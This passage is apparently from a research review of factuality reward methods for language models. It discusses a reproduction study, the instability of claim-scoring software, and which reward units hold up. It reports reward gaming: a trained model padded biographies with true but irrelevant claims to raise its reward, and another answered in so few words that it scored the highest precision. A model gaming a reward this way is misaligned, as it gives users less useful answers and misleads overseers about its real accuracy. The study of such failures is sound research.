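The table omits FAITH, which answered in so few words that its biographies contained 0.4 supported claims on average. This gave it the highest precision on biographies and the lowest recall. The only other significant improvement was a rise of 0.017 in FactGRPO's combined score on biographies when only relevant claims counted.

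Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims because the relevance term contributed too little to offset them. Of FactGRPO's biographies, 36% contained at least one such claim. This confirms that models can earn reward by padding. However, the same filter lowered the untrained model's precision by 7 and 13 points, so the padding didn't come mainly from training. The filter was also too strict. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 55% of the claims it had removed were irrelevant.

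The study found that the measurements were unstable. Two runs of the scoring software extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the responses. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points, far more than most of the training methods changed it. The software also rejected many true claims. Where the two researchers who checked claims by hand agreed, it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward that penalizes every rejected claim would therefore often penalize true ones.

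The null result has limits. The team trained small add-on sets of weights instead of the full models, and trained each method only once. FactGRPO got about a tenth of its original training. Longer training might still produce the gains that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported, which were 23.1 percentage points fewer false claims and 23% more correct ones, averaged over six benchmarks. In the rerun in *Only Say What You Know*, a claim-based reward improved Llama 3.1 8B by more than six points, which suggests that the training setup matters a great deal.

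### What holds up for each unit

The strongest case is for judging accuracy claim by claim, since one sentence can mix true and false information. The case for rewarding the share of correct claims is weaker. This reward can improve accuracy, but the gains vary widely between models and training setups. It also needs a separate relevance check with enough weight to discourage padding.

CorVer provides the cleanest evidence for sentence-level rewards, because its developers changed where the reward went and kept the signal the same. The gain was modest and was for short answers. FactAlign's sentence loss also helped in its developers' test, but the reproduction didn't test that loss separately, so nobody has independently confirmed the benefit for long answers.

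Penalizing single words looks promising when the source documents are available and the judge can locate the error precisely. In BALTO's own tests, the benefit quickly disappeared when the penalty spread to correct words. The reproduction didn't include BALTO, Binary RAR, CorVer, CURE or the rubric rewards, so it provides no evidence for or against them.

A single verdict on the whole answer is still a serious option for reducing false claims, even though it doesn't show where they are. If answers without doubtful claims pass more often, the model can learn to leave such claims out. But the verdict has to be combined with something that protects useful content, such as a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model or a rubric of points to cover. No published experiment has yet compared applying Binary RAR's verdicts to the whole answer with applying them only to the sentences that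 contradict the evidence.
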